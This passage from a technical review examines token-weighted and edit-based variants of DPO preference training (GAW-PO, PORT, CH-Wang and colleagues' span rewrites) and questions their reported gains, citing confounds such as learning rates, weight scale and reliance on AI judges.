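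GAW-PO's lead of 0.97 points is too large to attribute to chance, but its higher learning rate could account for much of it. GAW-PO trained with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, five times the rate for DPO, TIS-DPO and AAO and twice the rate for TI-DPO. With equal rates, GAW-PO and DPO performed similarly at larger values of $\beta$.

The rival methods may also have been at a disadvantage, because Dutulescu and colleagues fixed two thresholds in AAO that the original method learns, and trained TI-DPO without one of its loss terms. Huang and colleagues found an even worse result for TI-DPO. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it won 35.4% of AlpacaEval comparisons, while DPO won 49.0% and the model won 33.6% before any preference training. TI-DPO's small gain over the starting model may simply be due to unsuitable settings, so it provides little evidence about the weights.

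### Weights for wrong labels

Some pairs have the wrong label, which is a worse problem than a bad sentence in a good response. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses token weights to limit the damage. The method matches the two responses by position, so the tenth token of one is compared with the tenth token of the other. If the model gives the rejected token a much higher probability than the chosen one, the method treats this as a sign of a bad label and lowers the weight of both tokens.

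Most tests of PORT used data in which 20 to 40% of the labels had been deliberately reversed. With 30% reversed in AlpacaFarm, a dataset of simulated human feedback, GPT-4 preferred the PORT model to the starting model in 67.6% of comparisons, compared with 56.8% for the DPO model. Both began from Llama 2 7B. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, a classifier rated 55% of PORT's responses safe and 42% of DPO's. This advantage grew from 11 percentage points with 20% of labels reversed to 15 with 40%.

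These gains are large, but they don't address the complaint about DPO, which concerns responses that are rightly preferred but still contain something bad. Flipping labels doesn't create such cases.

It is also unclear how much the differences between weights contributed. With the settings Zhu and colleagues chose, every weight lies between 1.11 and 2.02. Since $\beta$ multiplies all of them, the weighting resembles raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to about 0.15 and adding some variation. In their tuning runs, the log-probability gap between chosen and rejected responses more than tripled when they raised the overall scale of the weights from 0.5 to 1.5. Changing how much the weights vary had a much smaller effect. They didn't include equal weights at the larger scale in these runs, which would have separated the effect of scale from the effect of variation.

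### Rewriting the disliked passages

Instead of weighting a bad passage in a chosen response, a developer can rewrite the passage, then use the edited version as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. Training on this pair pushes directly against the bad passage, which nonnegative weights can't do.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues tried this with the disliked spans from their December 2025 annotation study. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had written the answers, rewrote the spans one at a time from left to right, using the annotator's reasons. An answer with five disliked spans therefore produced a chain of six versions. The researchers trained models on several kinds of pairs from these chains, and four people compared the models' answers to 40 new prompts. The Elo ratings come from 263 such comparisons.

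| Training data | Number of pairs | Human-judged Elo |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | – | 1383 |
| Imitation of the final rewrites only | – | 1377 |
| Ordinary pairs of two responses | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and first edit | 277 | 1525 |
| Original answer and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| Each version and the next, reduced in number | 277 | 1620 |
| Each version and the next | 1,303 | 1634 |

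The last row is 169 points above ordinary pairs, so people should prefer the model trained on edits about 73% of the time. The 95% interval runs from 4 to 247 points, or 51% to 81%, so the edits probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

The models compared also differed in their starting point and loss function. All the models trained on edits started from the one that had imitated the final rewrites, while the model trained on ordinary pairs started from the original. That imitation didn't raise the rating by itself, but it may have prepared the model for the next stage. The researchers also tried four loss functions for each kind of pair and kept the one that did best on validation data, which was DPO for ordinary pairs and APO-down for the edits.

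It is also unclear whether the gain came from isolating the bad passages. Pairing the original with the final rewrite mixes all the edits together, yet it gave 1612, close to the best result. Pairs that contained only the first edit isolated one passage each and gave just 1525. A simpler explanation is that the rewrites improved the chosen responses, and Pan and colleagues also found that the quality of the chosen responses matters most.

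CH-Wang and colleagues report that standard DPO training on the stepwise edits sometimes ended in catastrophic degeneration. Pairs built from these edits should show especially clearly which passage mattered, but their long shared endings also raise the risk of likelihood displacement. The intermediate versions may also have been worse than the researchers hoped, since an answer with half its faults fixed can be inconsistent in style.

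Token weights might be useful here. A weight of 0 on the unchanged text that follows each edit would limit DPO's direct effect to the words that changed. CH-Wang and colleagues had human marks that could have guided such weights, but used the marks only for rewriting.

### Human marks and AI judges

People play a small part in most of these experiments, even though the complaint about DPO concerns human preferences. GPT-4o scored the sentences used to train the 2D-DPO models, and GPT-4 Turbo then scored the trained models, so the method may have succeeded partly by teaching them to write what GPT-4 models score highly. GPT-4o-mini judged AttentionPO. Zhao and colleagues trained Se-DPO on labels from reward models and evaluated it on benchmarks with AI judges. GAW-PO's benchmarks have checkable answers, so they avoid a judge's biases, but they don't measure whether people like the responses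 better.

One of PORT's published successes shows how an automatic score can mislead. A prompt asked how to take a sister for a walk by the river and push her in. The PORT model replied with a rambling account of Mother's Day and a trip to a winery. The safety classifier correctly counted this reply as harmless, but it was a poor answer.

AI judges are of some use for such comparisons. CH-Wang and colleagues had one rate the same seven models on a larger set of prompts, and it ranked them in nearly the same order as the human judges did. But it overstated the advantage of the stepwise edits over ordinary pairs, putting it at 253 Elo points when the human judges put it at 169. A judge with that tendency could make a modest improvement look large.

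A benchmark gain also doesn't show that a method has put its weights in the right places. The evidence for the weights in these studies is mainly overall scores and a few highlighted examples. A more direct test would compare the weights with passages that people have marked, such as the liked and disliked spans from CH-Wang and colleagues. If GAW-PO's weights reflect what people object to, they should be higher inside the disliked spans of a rejected response than outside them. For AttentionPO, the liked and disliked spans together should get more weight than unmarked text.

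Such a test would have to allow for inexact matches, because those annotators rarely highlighted exactly the same words. Comparing whole sentences would be fairer, since the workers in Wu, Hu and colleagues' 2023 study usually agreed on which sentences contained an error even when they disagreed about where the error began. Even a perfect match wouldn't show how much each fault mattered to the person's choice, so the annotators would also have to say which of the faults they marked decided it.
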